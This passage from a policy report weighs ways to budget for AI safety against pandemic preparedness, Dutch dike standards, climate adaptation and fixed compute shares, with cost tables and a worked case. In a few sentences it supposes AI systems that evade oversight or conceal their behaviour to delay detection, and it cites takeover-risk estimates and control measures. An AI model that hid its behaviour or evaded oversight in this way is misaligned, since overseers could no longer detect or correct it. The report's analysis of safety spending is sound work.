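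Researchers in other fields have had somewhat more success. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked with their opponents, and about 34 percent said their beliefs had changed. Another 24 percent said their beliefs had not changed, and 41 percent said it was complicated.

The two sides can agree on a budget even if they end up with different beliefs. Before a test begins, they could agree on what counts as a positive result and on the budget that will follow each outcome, such as the $14.6 billion and $9.2 billion in the METR example. The sceptics might accept the higher figure because they think society will almost certainly never have to pay it. But they would also have to accept $9.2 billion a year after a negative result, and a sceptic who thinks the right budget is zero has little reason to agree to that.

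## Budgeting for capacity, as in pandemic preparedness

Experts also disagree about how often pandemics will occur, but planners rarely try to settle the question before asking for money. They list the capacities a country would need in a crisis, such as vaccine factories and laboratories that can identify a new virus, estimate the cost of each, and ask governments to fund the list. People only have to agree that a crisis is likely enough to prepare for, not on how likely it is. Covid-19, which Jones used to judge how much people would give up for safety, showed planners which capacities had been missing.

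### What the lists contain and what governments paid

One of the most detailed lists, the White House's *American Pandemic Preparedness* (2021), totals $65.3 billion above existing budgets, spread over seven to ten years.

| Capacity | Cost |
|---|---|
| Vaccines | $24.2 billion |
| Medicines | $11.8 billion |
| Public health services at home and abroad | $9.3 billion |
| Early warning and monitoring | $5.4 billion |
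| Protective equipment and other vital supplies | $5.2 billion |
| Diagnostic tests | $5.0 billion |
| Laboratory safety and prevention of biological weapons | $2.0 billion |
| Regulation and networks for clinical trials | $1.6 billion |
| Management | $0.8 billion |

Many of the goals are easy to check. One is to design, test and review a vaccine within 100 days of recognising a new threat, and to make enough for every American within 130 days and for the world within 200. The first Covid-19 vaccines took 314 days to design and test, already a record. According to ASCP's news digest *Biden Administration Seeking $65B For Future Pandemic Preparedness* (2021), the White House asked Congress for at least $15 billion immediately. The spending bill meant to provide part of the money stalled in the Senate.

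In the same year, a panel set up by the G20, a group of large economies, called for at least $75 billion of extra international funding over five years, or $15 billion a year. This would at least double existing spending, according to the National Academy of Medicine's *G20 High Level Independent Panel Releases Report on Financing the Global Commons*. Each year, $10 billion would go to a new fund against health threats and $5 billion to international institutions such as the World Health Organization, according to Harvard Kennedy School.

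Devpolicy's *Coughing up the funds for pandemic preparedness* (2022) reported that donors had publicly pledged $1.3 billion to a new World Bank fund by September 2022, against an estimated need of $10 billion a year. Total pledges had reached $1.7 billion by July 2023, according to WHO (2023). Two years after the panel's report, pledges therefore covered about a sixth of one year's estimated need.

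The WHO and World Bank's *Analysis of Pandemic Preparedness and Response (PPR) architecture, financing needs, gaps* (2022) gives a broader estimate of $31.1 billion a year. Low- and middle-income countries need $26.4 billion of this for their own systems, and the rest is for regional and global work. Surveillance and early warning is the largest item, at $13.3 billion. The WHO and World Bank estimate that at least $10.5 billion a year has no likely source of funding, assuming countries spend 3 percent of their public health budgets on preparedness. If they spend only 1 percent, the gap is $12.8 billion.

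Investment in pandemic preparedness is on the order of $10 billion a year, according to *Financing the Pandemic Cycle* (Fan, Kim and colleagues, 2024). That is about a third of the estimated need, but nobody can measure the shortfall accurately because preparedness has no formal definition, according to a review of the research, *Financing for pandemic preparedness* (Duran Fernandez, 2024). Estimates of AI safety spending have the same problem.

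The 100-day target has become an international project, the 100 Days Mission, which also covers tests and medicines. In January 2026 its secretariat reported that the target could not be met in many areas, according to Health Policy Watch's *Geopolitical risk is undermining global pandemic preparedness*. Investment in the necessary research had continued to fall through 2024, and governments made major cuts to health and research budgets in 2025. CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccine development, needs $3.6 billion for its next five-year strategy. It had secured $1.1 billion, including money left over from earlier funding, according to Devex's *CEPI seeks $2.5B to address health threats, including AI-enabled risks*.

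### When the probability can stay open

Planners can safely leave the probability open if the items on their list are worth buying at every plausible estimate. Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023), in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, provide a way to test this for one item, spare capacity to make vaccines. Their calculation has four steps:

1. They use records of epidemics since 1600 to work out how much rarer large epidemics are than small ones, and the past 20 years to estimate how often epidemics begin. A pandemic at least as severe as Covid-19 then comes about once in 105 years.
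2. For each size of pandemic, they add up the deaths, valued at a world average of $1.3 million each, the lost output and the future earnings that pupils lose when schools close. The expected loss is $712 billion a year, nearly three quarters of it from deaths.
3. They cost a programme that would let the world vaccinate 70 percent of its population within six months. It needs $60 billion at the start and $5 billion a year for upkeep.
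4. They compare this with waiting until a pandemic arrives before building factories. Building early finishes the vaccination campaign about seven months sooner. It adds $539 billion of expected benefits and $35 billion of expected costs, for a net gain of $504 billion.

Other estimates of how often a pandemic like Covid-19 will occur are higher. *Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Che and colleagues) cites a forecast of at least once every 50 years. The WHO and World Bank cite a yearly chance of 2.5 to 3.3 percent, or once every 30 to 40 years, and the White House uses one every 20 years to illustrate its economic case. The highest estimate is about five times the lowest, but the vaccine programme is worthwhile at all of them, and Glennerster and colleagues find that it would remain so unless pandemics were 20 times rarer than they estimate.

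This test is much harder to pass in the worked case, where the experts' estimates differ a hundredfold. By the optimistic group's estimate, the first dollar spent prevents only 20 cents of loss. To satisfy that group, an item would have to be at least five times as effective as the formula assumes, or have some other benefit.

People who agree that an item is worth buying still have to decide how much to buy. In Glennerster and colleagues' model, spending $30 billion on factories at the start produces a net gain of $303 billion. The next $30 billion adds $201 billion, and a further $53 billion adds about the same amount again. The model would therefore justify a programme larger than $60 billion, but Glennerster and colleagues chose that size partly because a much larger one might exceed what governments could budget for or agree on.

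### Capacity with everyday uses

Preparedness can offset part of its cost between crises. The White House expects the capacities it lists to improve the treatment and tracking of ordinary infections. Glennerster and colleagues assume that governments can recover 70 percent of the cost by renting spare factories to companies that make routine vaccines.

Regular use also shows whether the capacity works. During Covid-19, the manufacturer Emergent BioSolutions failed to deliver vaccine under its reserve contracts because of contamination. The White House opposes keeping factories idle for emergencies and wants them to make other products until a pandemic begins.

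If every dollar of safety spending in the worked case also brought 70 cents of ordinary benefits, such as fewer data leaks, its net cost would be 30 cents. The middle group's best budget would then rise from $3.5 billion to $9.5 billion a year. The optimistic group would still spend nothing, because by its estimate a dollar of spending prevents only 20 cents of loss. If the ordinary benefits exceeded 80 cents per dollar, all three groups would support at least some spending.

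### Extreme biological risks

Planners have Covid-19 as a recent example, but they have none for a pandemic that could kill everyone. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, estimate that bringing health systems everywhere up to minimum international standards would cost $250 billion over a century. They assume that this would cut the risk of extinction by a relative 1 percent. They chose a low figure because the designers of such a disease would probably try to defeat medical defences.

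The cost per year of life saved is the programme's cost divided by the expected number of life-years it saves. If extinction would eliminate 10,000 trillion life-years, counting future generations, and has a 2 percent chance of happening within a century, the expected loss is 200 trillion life-years. A $250 billion programme that prevents 1 percent of that loss saves 2 trillion life-years, at 12.5 cents each.

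Millett and Snyder-Beattie repeat the calculation with probability estimates from three sources. The last column of the table discounts future benefits and costs by 5 percent a year, so distant generations hardly count.

| Source of the probability | Chance of extinction in a century | Cost per life-year, all generations | Cost per life-year, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey at a 2008 conference | 0.05–2% | $0.125–$5 | $1,300–$52,000 |
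| Risk assessments of research on dangerous viruses | 0.00016–0.008% | $31–$1,600 | $330,000–$16 million |
| Extrapolation from past wars and terrorist attacks | 0.005–0.014% | $18–$50 | $190,000–$500,000 |

If future generations count fully, the programme looks cheap in every row. With discounting, only the survey's probabilities bring the cost below $100,000 per life-year, which Millett and Snyder-Beattie describe as a reasonable price for health care in rich countries. The discounted costs differ more than 12,000-fold, almost entirely because the probability estimates differ. The 1 percent reduction is also an assumption. Budgeting from a capacity list therefore does little to avoid the dispute about probability when the danger is extinction and whoever sets the budget cares mainly about people alive today.

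Millett and Snyder-Beattie call their estimates rough and recommend more research before anyone commits large sums. They also point to some cheap measures. The treaty banning biological weapons has a support staff of three, which costs less than $1 million a year, while the organisation that enforces the chemical weapons ban had a budget of about $77 million in 2017.

### Who writes the list

People who draw up a list of needs often work for organisations that would receive the money. They may believe in every item, but they have little reason to leave any out. According to a review cited by the WHO and World Bank, a narrow list can cost less than $1 per person a year, while one that covers prevention, detection and response costs $3 to $5. The WHO and World Bank's own estimate for surveillance, based on an analysis of WHO's emergencies programme, is well above the G20 panel's. Their estimate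 for research and supplies is lower than the panel's, partly because they allow for smaller stockpiles. The two totals are still close.

Brown, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *The Cost of Pandemic Preparedness*, argue that the main cost estimates rely on each other, which gives a false impression of independent support. The Brownstone Institute, an American organisation that opposed Covid lockdowns, supported their research, but this criticism is easy to check because the WHO and World Bank say they built their estimate from the G20 panel's work and a cost estimate by the consultancy McKinsey. The agreement between their estimate and the panel's total is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

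Brown and colleagues also object that the cost estimates leave out what else the money could buy. They calculate that the requested funding equals 25 to 55 percent of the world's health aid, which also pays for fighting diseases that kill people every year. Aid for basic health care fell from $3.4 billion in 2019 to $2.3 billion in 2020, while donors were paying for the Covid-19 response.

Planners also need to compare the items on a list with each other. The later chapter by Glennerster and colleagues cites a trial in Bangladesh in which free surgical masks reduced symptomatic infections by more than 11 percent. Whether a government should buy more masks or more vaccine factories depends on what another dollar would achieve in each case. Planners cannot learn that from a list of needs and prices, so they have to return to cost-benefit analysis.

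### Alarm and neglect

Preparedness is easiest to fund just after a disaster. The G20 High Level Independent Panel's *A Global Deal for Our Pandemic Age* (2021) warned that the next pandemic would very likely come within a decade. Five years later, the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *Fifth Implementation Report* described sharp budget cuts, the closure of major American programmes and dependence on a few funders.

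One explanation for underspending on pandemic preparedness is that countries hope to benefit from each other's spending. A country that builds vaccine factories in advance competes less for supplies in a crisis, which helps countries that built none. But Glennerster and colleagues calculate that the United States would gain $61 billion from such a programme even if it acted alone, so this can only partly explain the underspending. Fading fear of pandemics probably matters too, since voters notice a tax or a cut in services but not a pandemic that their country was ready for.

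Interruptions in funding waste money governments have already spent. Glennerster and colleagues assume that vaccine capacity loses 8 percent of its value each year without upkeep. At that rate, it would lose a third in five years and more than half in ten. They warned in 2023 that companies were already closing or converting factories that had made Covid-19 vaccines.

AI capacity could lose its value much faster, because a test written for one generation of models may be useless for the next. If a $1 billion testing programme lost half its value each year, keeping it up to date would cost $500 million a year, or $5 billion over a decade. A large initial grant would do little good without a commitment to fund upkeep.

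### A short list for AI

The list below applies the method to the worked case. All costs are rough estimates, based on figures from other fields, on Anthropic's spending or on stated assumptions.

| Capacity | Estimated yearly cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Independent testing of models | $0.1 billion | Similar to the budget for enforcing the chemical weapons ban |
| Security of model weights | $1 billion | Assumes 400 extra security staff at each of five developers, at $500,000 each |
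| Incident detection and response | $0.5 billion | Early warning and monitoring in the American pandemic plan, spread over ten years |
| Reserve compute for safety work | $5 billion | 6 percent of research compute, if that makes up 42 percent of development cost |
| Total | $6.6 billion | 3.3 percent of development cost |

The testing figure is also close to the British AI taskforce's initial funding of £100 million. Both percentages for reserve compute come from Anthropic, the first from July 2026 and the second from 2025.

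A budget-setter could check whether each capacity works. Testers could look for a flaw deliberately planted in a model, and hired attackers could try to steal a set of weights. An unannounced drill would show how quickly a response team could shut down a misbehaving system. A government could order the reserve compute switched to safety work for a day and see whether researchers were ready to use it.

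If the whole list worked as well as the formula assumes, it would cost $66 billion over the decade and prevent $73 billion of expected loss by the middle group's estimate. That is a net gain of $7 billion, compared with about $15 billion from the same group's best budget of $3.5 billion a year. The list would prevent more than $700 billion of expected loss by the pessimistic group's estimate and about $7 billion by the optimistic group's.

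Reserve compute makes up three quarters of the cost, and its size is based on one company's habits rather than an estimate of what a crisis would require. Reserving 3 percent of research compute instead of 6 would cut the total to $4.1 billion a year, while 12 percent would raise it to $11.6 billion. The method identifies things to buy but provides little help in deciding how much compute to reserve.

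Renting out the reserve chips between emergencies would recover some of the money, as with vaccine factories. However, developers might use the chips for capability research, which would increase the risk the reserve was meant to reduce. A government could rent only to hospitals and universities, probably for less money. Either way, the chips would not be used for safety work until an emergency began.

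### No equivalent of a vaccine

Vaccines and medicines make up 55 percent of the American pandemic plan's budget, and the AI list has no equivalent. Researchers know of 26 families of viruses that infect humans, and the White House proposed studying at least one representative of each before the next pandemic. Scientists designed Covid-19 vaccines within days of learning the virus's genetic code because they had nearly 20 years of research on related viruses.

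Nobody has a comparable list of the ways people could lose control of an advanced AI system, or a remedy known to work. Testing safety methods on models trained to misbehave is the closest equivalent to studying a representative virus, but researchers don't yet know whether a method that works on those models would work on a system more capable than its overseers. A government can fund research into this question, but the research might not find an answer, so deciding how much to spend would require an estimate of how effective the research is.

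The capacities on the AI list could still help. Testing might reveal that a model evades oversight, better security would make theft harder, and a response team might shut down a dangerous system early. But a response has to begin with detection. Mark Lucera, CEPI's director of strategy, writes in *From pandemic to preparedness* (2026) that the 100 days for developing a vaccine start only after someone has detected and characterised the threat. An AI system that concealed its behaviour could delay detection until it was too late to act.

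If the four capacities worked against theft and misuse but not loss of control, they could address only part of the preventable risk. If that part were half, they would prevent about $37 billion of expected loss over the decade at the middle group's estimate, little more than half their cost.

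## Budgeting to a safety standard, as in flood defence and climate adaptation

One way to decide how much of each capacity to buy is to use a safety standard. Someone first sets the highest tolerable risk, engineers work out what measures would meet that limit, and the cost of those measures becomes the budget. The Netherlands has planned its flood defences this way since the 1950s.

### The height of a dike

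In February 1953 the sea broke through Dutch dikes in 67 places and killed more than 1,800 people. The government set up the Delta Commission to prevent another flood like it, and mathematicians in Amsterdam worked out how to choose the height of the new dikes. *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (Van Dantzig, 1956) describes the method.

Engineers had once built dikes to withstand the highest flood on record. But 50 years of tide measurements at Hook of Holland showed no upper limit. Every extra 21 centimetres or so halved the chance that the sea would go higher in a given year, so any dike leaves some risk. The calculation has four steps:

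1. The yearly chance of a flood is p₀e^(−αX), where p₀ is the chance at the dike's present height, X is the number of metres added and α is how fast the chance falls with height.
2. A flood destroys everything on the land behind the dike, worth V. At an interest rate r, a fund large enough to pay for all expected future floods is p₀Ve^(−αX)/r.
3. Raising the dike costs a fixed sum plus m for each metre.
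4. The fund and the building cost together are smallest when the last centimetre of dike saves exactly what it costs, which gives

X = (1/α) ln(αp₀V / rm)

This is the marginal rule again, and the formula has the same shape as the one for the best budget in the worked case.

Several inputs were poorly known, so Van Dantzig also calculated the height with every input at the pessimistic end of its range. For a dike 4.25 metres high with a 0.38 percent yearly chance of flooding, the formula above adds about 2.1 metres. Allowing for sinking land and a rising sea brought the total to 6.73 metres. Because it was unlikely that every input would be that bad, Van Dantzig judged roughly 6 metres to be safe enough.

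These figures include a doubling of V to cover human lives and the disruption a flood causes. Van Dantzig thought no scientist could determine this factor and left it to the authorities. Doubling V adds only about 27 centimetres to the dike, because the height depends on the logarithm of V. Even a hundredfold error in the probability would change the height by 1.8 metres, at a cost of about 75 million guilders, while the 1953 flood did at least 1.5 billion guilders of damage. Dutch planners could afford to be cautious because extra safety was cheap compared with the loss.

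The Delta Commission recommended that central Holland's defences withstand any flood with a yearly probability above 1 in 10,000. Later planners could use that figure without repeating the calculation, but a fixed probability goes out of date as the land behind the dike becomes more valuable. *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas* (Eijgenraam, 2009) shows that in a growing economy planners should control the expected yearly loss instead, so the tolerable chance of a flood falls as the possible damage rises. A fixed limit on the probability of an AI catastrophe would also go out of date if more capable systems could do more harm.

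### The present Dutch standards and what they cost

Dutch law now bases flood protection on the risk to each person. By 2050, the yearly chance of dying in a flood should be no higher than 1 in 100,000 for anyone behind the main defences, according to the Delta Programme, the government's plan for flood safety and fresh water. For comparison, TU Delft's *Safety Standards* puts the average Dutch person's yearly chance of dying in traffic at about 4 in 100,000. For each stretch of dike, the law sets a limit value, the minimum the dike must meet, and a stricter signal value, at which its managers should start preparing an upgrade (PreventionWeb, *Implementing new safety norms in the Netherlands*).

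A danger that could kill many people at once can still fall within a limit on individual risk. Suppose the two million deaths in the worked case were spread evenly over a world population of eight billion. Even if the pessimistic group is right, each person's yearly chance of dying would be about 1 in 400,000. That is well within the Dutch limit, so the standard would require no safety spending. TU Delft therefore separates individual risk from societal risk, which also depends on how many people are exposed. Dutch law requires more than the basic level of protection where a flood could cause many deaths or very large economic damage.

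The yearly budget depends on what you count, as it does for AI safety. Rijksfinanciën's *Water Fund* gives the state's investment in water safety, while the Delta Programme's *Choosing, sharing and adapting* compares the money expected up to 2050 with the cost of the planned measures. DutchNews' *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns* (2026) gives the broadest total.

| What is counted | Amount | Per year |
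|---|---|---|
| State investment in water safety, 2021 | €519 million | €0.5 billion |
| Delta Programme, expected budget for 2015–2050 | €29 billion | €0.8 billion |
| Delta Programme, expected cost for 2015–2050 | €38 billion, give or take €4 billion | €1.1 billion |
| All spending on flood defence, fresh water and climate-proofing, 2026 | About 1% of GDP | Just over €11 billion |
| Minimum the delta commissioner recommends | 2% of GDP | About €22 billion |

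Most of the main flood defences do not yet meet the safety standards that became law in 2017. The upgrade programme covers about 2,000 kilometres of dike, of which 219 kilometres are finished or have passed inspection. The ministry pays half the cost, and the water authorities, the regional bodies that manage the dikes, pay the other half. The expected budget covers about three quarters of the expected cost. The shortfall arose mainly because inspectors found that more dikes needed work than planners had thought.

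The standard itself can also be disputed. The government told the Dutch lower house of parliament that a dike project on the island of Schiermonnikoog is on hold while officials discuss which standard should apply. The programme pays for each phase of a project only after the previous one is complete, so it has not committed itself to a dike of the wrong size.

### Spending in stages

Flood planners can take cheap steps now and prepare expensive defences, building them only when measurements show a need. This way, they avoid having to choose between a dike built for the worst forecast, which may prove unnecessary, and one built for the best forecast, which may be too low.

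The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, adopted London's flood plan, Thames Estuary 2100, in 2012 to protect more than a million people. Its designers assumed that the sea would rise about 90 centimetres by 2100, but checked that they could extend the defences to cope with 2.7 metres. The first steps are to maintain and raise existing walls and to keep land free for later works. The largest step is to upgrade or replace the Thames Barrier, a set of movable gates across the river, by about 2070. The agency tracks ten indicators, including sea level, the condition of the defences and how often the barrier closes. After the plan's first full review, in 2023, the agency decided that walls upstream of the barrier should be raised by 2050, 15 years earlier than planned.

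In 2013, Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues in the Netherlands turned this kind of planning into a general method called dynamic adaptive policy pathways. For each measure, planners find the conditions under which it would no longer meet the standard. They then draw something like a metro map, with a line for each measure and stations where they could switch to another. Finally, they choose what to monitor and which reading will trigger a switch.

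The trigger has to come early enough to allow for planning and construction. Suppose a barrier can cope with another 60 centimetres of sea level rise, the sea is rising by 1 centimetre a year, and a replacement takes 30 years to plan and build. Planners can wait to start until the sea has risen 30 centimetres. If the rate is 2 centimetres a year, they have to start at once.

The Dutch plan published in September 2026 also works in stages. Planners will keep strengthening dikes, reserve space beside all large bodies of water for later upgrades, and prepare for the storm surge barriers to reach the end of their service lives after 2050 (Deltaprogramma (2026)).

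In the worked case, society could start with the middle group's $3.5 billion a year and prepare to move to $15 billion. If the pessimistic group is right, each year at the lower level costs society about $33 billion more than necessary. If the optimistic group is right, starting at $15 billion would waste about $14 billion a year. Staging the spending therefore saves money only if a reliable trigger for the increase would come fairly soon.

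### Finding the futures in which a plan fails

Planners still need to know which conditions matter. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed robust decision making for this purpose. The analyst simulates a proposed plan in hundreds or thousands of possible futures and looks for what the failures have in common. The parties wait until after this analysis to discuss whether those conditions are likely enough to justify changing the plan. Many applications score each plan by its regret, which is how much worse it performs in a given future than the best available plan for that future.

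In 2012 Lempert and two climate scientists, Ryan Sriver and Klaus Keller, applied the method to the Port of Los Angeles. The port had to decide whether to strengthen four facilities against extreme sea level rise at their next upgrade or wait for a later one. The simulated futures differed in how fast the sea would rise, whether the rise would suddenly accelerate, how storm surges would change and how long each facility would stay in use. Early strengthening deserved serious consideration at only one facility. At the other three, it would have been worth considering only if it cost far less than estimated. The port could therefore decide about those three without resolving the dispute about sea level.

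The same approach can narrow the dispute in the worked case. Spending $5 billion a year is better than spending nothing if the ten-year chance of catastrophe is above 0.79 percent. If safety spending is only a tenth as effective, that threshold rises to 5.3 percent. The parties can then debate whether the risk exceeds these thresholds without agreeing on an exact figure. But the method doesn't settle the budget here, because the three groups' estimates lie on both sides of the point at which the decision would change, whereas the port's estimates fell far from it.

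### Stated needs and actual money

Budgets can fall far short of a stated need, as they have for climate adaptation in developing countries. The UN Environment Programme's 2026 *Adaptation Gap Report* estimates that these countries will need about $305 billion a year by 2035. According to Global Issues' *‘The world is not ready’* (2026), international public funding was between $28.2 billion and $31.7 billion in 2024, about a tenth of the 2035 estimate.

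Governments agreed in 2025 to aim to triple this funding by 2035. Even tripling it would cover only 20 to 29 percent of the estimated need after inflation. That estimate leaves out private companies' own needs, which could double it.

The previous year's report put the need at 12 to 14 times the funding, based on needs of $310 billion to $365 billion and funding of $26 billion in 2023 (Capacity4dev's *Adaptation Gap Report 2025*). Funding grew by only about $1 billion between 2023 and 2024, so most of the drop in the ratio in 2026 must come from how the two reports count needs and funding.

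The Dutch shortfall is far smaller. The Netherlands is a rich country paying to protect itself, which probably explains much of the difference. But it also has a legal standard, a deadline and authorities that have to pay, whereas no government is legally responsible for the $305 billion.

### Applying a standard to the worked case

Suppose society decides that the ten-year chance of catastrophe must not exceed 0.6 percent. If the optimistic group is right, the risk is already 0.1 percent and the standard costs nothing. If the middle group is right, spending has to cut the risk from 1 percent to 0.6 percent, which takes about $8 billion a year, or 4 percent of development cost. If the pessimistic group is right, the risk is 10 percent and spending can't bring it below 5 percent, so no budget is large enough to meet the standard.

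A standard therefore still requires an estimate of the probability. Dutch engineers can estimate the chance of a flood from tide records, but an AI regulator would have to decide whose estimate to believe before it could tell whether a developer complied.

For the middle group, the cost also rises steeply as the standard approaches the half of the risk that spending can't remove.

| Highest tolerable ten-year risk | Yearly cost if the middle group is right | Share of development cost |
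|---|---|---|
| 0.75% | $3.5 billion | 1.7% |
| 0.6% | $8 billion | 4% |
| 0.55% | $11.5 billion | 5.8% |
| 0.51% | $19.6 billion | 9.8% |
| 0.5% | Impossible at any price | – |

The first row is the middle group's best budget from the cost-benefit calculation. Moving from that budget to 0.6 percent costs an extra $46 billion over the decade and prevents $30 billion of expected loss. Someone who believes the middle group and still prefers the stricter standard is acting as though the catastrophe would cost $50 trillion instead of $20 trillion. That may be a reasonable view, but the higher figure isn't visible in the standard unless someone calculates it.

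If the pessimistic group is right, no budget is large enough to meet the standard. Society could instead postpone the most dangerous development until researchers find ways to prevent more of the risk. With a 10 percent risk, they would have to be able to prevent at least 94 percent of it, instead of half. A standard can therefore require delay where a cost-benefit calculation would lead society to spend $15 billion a year and accept the remaining 5.25 percent risk.

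### A monthly risk limit for AI companies

The AI Futures Project has proposed a standard of this kind, which would limit each leading company to a 1 percent existential risk per month. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk in advance, and the regulator would use a weighted average of their estimates.

The figure is based on what the AI Futures Project thinks the United States could achieve alone without falling behind China, not on a judgement about how much risk is tolerable. In the project's example, regulation lowers the total risk of an AI takeover to around 40 percent. Three companies that each added a 1 percent risk every month would reach that total in about 17 months.

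The AI Futures Project acknowledges that the limit is extremely loose by the standards of other industries. American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure condition at most one chance in a billion per flight hour. Spread over a month, the AI limit comes to about one chance in 73,000 per hour, nearly 14,000 times as high, for an outcome far worse than a plane crash. If airliners flew 100 million hours a year, the aviation limit would permit a given type of catastrophic failure about once a decade. Three AI companies at their limit would together have about a 30 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe each year.

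The two limits also rest on different evidence. Aircraft engineers can test parts until they fail, install backups and learn from past crashes. The AI assessors would have to judge systems that don't yet exist, while companies pressed them for low estimates. The AI Futures Project warns about this pressure and says a government could misuse the subjective assessments against a company it disliked.

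In the worked case, a limit of 1 percent a month would have no effect, because even the pessimistic group's 10 percent risk over a decade averages less than 0.1 percent a month. The limit matters only to people who expect a short period of very high risk.

### When a risk limit and a deadline conflict

A government that promises to limit the danger from AI may also have to promise not to delay development for long, because a rival country could catch up. In a November 2026 analysis, Gan finds that whether a government can keep both promises depends on how productive safety research is.

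Gan's main scenario uses the AI Futures Project's judgements. It begins when AI can fully automate coding and ends when AI outperforms top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. At full speed this takes 18 months, and a rival would need about a year to catch up, so development can take at most 30 months. The risk limit is about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies. Without any safety research, the final model's risk would be about 57 times the limit, so researchers have to halve it almost six times. If all compute went to safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total of 17.2 months.

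That fits within the 30 months, but only if safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes. At 57 percent of that productivity, the task would take the full 30 months even with no compute left for development. Below that level, the government can't keep both promises under any policy.

Gan also finds a policy that works if productivity is at least 69 percent of the assumed level. For the first year, the company puts all its compute into safety research. Its compute quadruples in that time, so it can then develop models at the original pace with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the rest for safety. At 69 percent productivity, this leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed in the main scenario. Customers get nothing for the whole 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value of five years' services. Gan leaves open whether any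 policy can work when productivity is between 57 and 69 percent.

With evidence that safety research is productive, the promises could be kept at a much smaller loss to customers. If the government could rule out productivity below the assumed level, 7.5 months of safety research at the start would be enough, and customers would lose only 4.1 percent of the five-year value. But the policy depends on early safety research remaining useful for later, stronger models. If half of that knowledge became obsolete, even the assumed productivity would be too low.

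In the model, slowing development can also increase the risk if safety research achieves nothing, because dangerous AI systems stay in use for longer at each level of ability. In that case, restricting research compute so that development takes 30 months raises the scenario's chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. A delay to meet a safety standard therefore needs a plan for what researchers will learn in the meantime.

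### Speed, warning signs and rivals

Staged planning works for flood defence because sea level changes slowly. Van Dantzig estimated that Dutch dikes would sink by about 70 centimetres a century relative to the water, and London has decades to plan a new barrier. In Gan's scenario, three quarters of the danger falls in the last three of the 18 months. If a safety measure took six months to prepare, starting it at the beginning of those three months would be too late. The expensive steps would have to be ready before anyone knew whether they were needed, which removes much of the saving from planning in stages.

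People who disagree about climate policy can still use the same tide gauge readings. AI has few such shared measurements. In the Forecasting Research Institute's exercise, concerned participants disagreed about whether a positive test for dangerous abilities would be alarming or reassuring. A government could set its triggers in advance, but people who interpret a test result differently would probably not accept the same trigger.

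The sea also doesn't respond to what the Dutch spend on flood defence, but if one AI developer pauses to meet a standard, its rivals may speed up to take the lead. Total risk may then fall by much less than the risk from that developer. The AI Futures Project would adjust its limit to what China does, tightening it if China regulated similarly and relaxing it if China accelerated. The tolerable level of risk, which a standard is supposed to fix before the budget is set, would then depend partly on a rival's choices.

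## Setting a fixed share for safety and deciding who pays for it

A government could avoid estimating the risk by requiring developers to devote a fixed share of their money or compute to safety. People who disagree about the chance of catastrophe could still accept such a rule, and an auditor could check compliance by measuring spending or compute use. But someone has to set the percentage and decide what total it applies to. The extra safety work also takes resources from elsewhere, so either customers get less service or capability research slows down.

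### Where the proposed shares come from

In a 2024 article in *Science*, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, as Gan notes. These budgets exclude the cost of serving customers, so a company that spends half its money on research and development would meet the target with a sixth of its whole budget. Because the target also covers ethical use, the amount left for preventing catastrophes could be much smaller.

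In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems more intelligent than people, and committed to this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the company wanted to signal how serious it was. One of Kahn's sources said the team never received a clear way to calculate the figure. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and the rest in the fourth.

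OpenAI also tied the promise to the compute it had in 2023. Suppose that was 100 units a year, and the total then doubled every year. Setting aside 20 units a year would take 20 percent of all compute in the first year but only 2.5 percent in the fourth. With five units a year, the share would fall from 5 percent to about 0.6 percent.

About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that the team never received anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and company leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more. OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024, after both team leaders resigned. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that the team had received only around 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware. Kahn's sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond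 to questions, but Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, also said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled for compute. Under the loosest reading of the pledge, OpenAI could have given the team 1 or 2 percent for three years without breaking the pledge.

The AI Futures Project proposes that AI companies use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve customers and at least 25 percent for published safety research. The customer minimum would let companies keep earning money while they did less capability research. The safety minimum would start at around 5 percent, low enough that the government could tolerate companies using all of it for disguised capability research. The government would raise it to 25 percent once the rule was producing safety research without much progress in capability. In the meantime, the AI Futures Project recommends pilots with a safety minimum of 5 to 20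 percent.

There is a stated reason for starting near 5 percent, but none for choosing 25 percent over 20 or 30. The AI Futures Project offers both of its main minimum shares as examples. OpenAI's 20 percent was a signal. A share of one third of research budgets would stay the same whether the chance of catastrophe was 0.1 or 10 percent.

The worked case gives a rough idea of what these shares would achieve. Suppose that half of the $200 billion yearly development cost goes to research, and that a given share of compute accounts for the same share of the total cost. The table compares each rule with spending nothing on safety over the decade.

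| Rule | Safety spending per year | Net gain if the pessimistic group is right | Net gain if the middle group is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of all compute | $10 billion | $765 billion | –$14 billion |
| A third of research budgets | $33 billion | $665 billion | –$233 billion |
| 20% of all compute | $40 billion | $600 billion | –$300 billion |
| 25% of all compute | $50 billion | $500 billion | –$400 billion |

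If the pessimistic group is right, all four rules are far better than doing nothing, but none matches the $800 billion gain from spending $15 billion a year, that group's best budget. If the middle group is right, all four rules cost more than they are worth. The groups could adopt a fixed share without settling their dispute, but they would still disagree about whether it was worth the money.

The larger shares make more sense if safety work is less effective, or the possible loss greater, than the worked case assumes. If safety work is only a tenth as effective, the pessimistic group's best budget is about $35 billion a year, close to a third of research budgets. If the catastrophe would kill the whole American population, the three groups' best budgets range from $18 billion to $41 billion.

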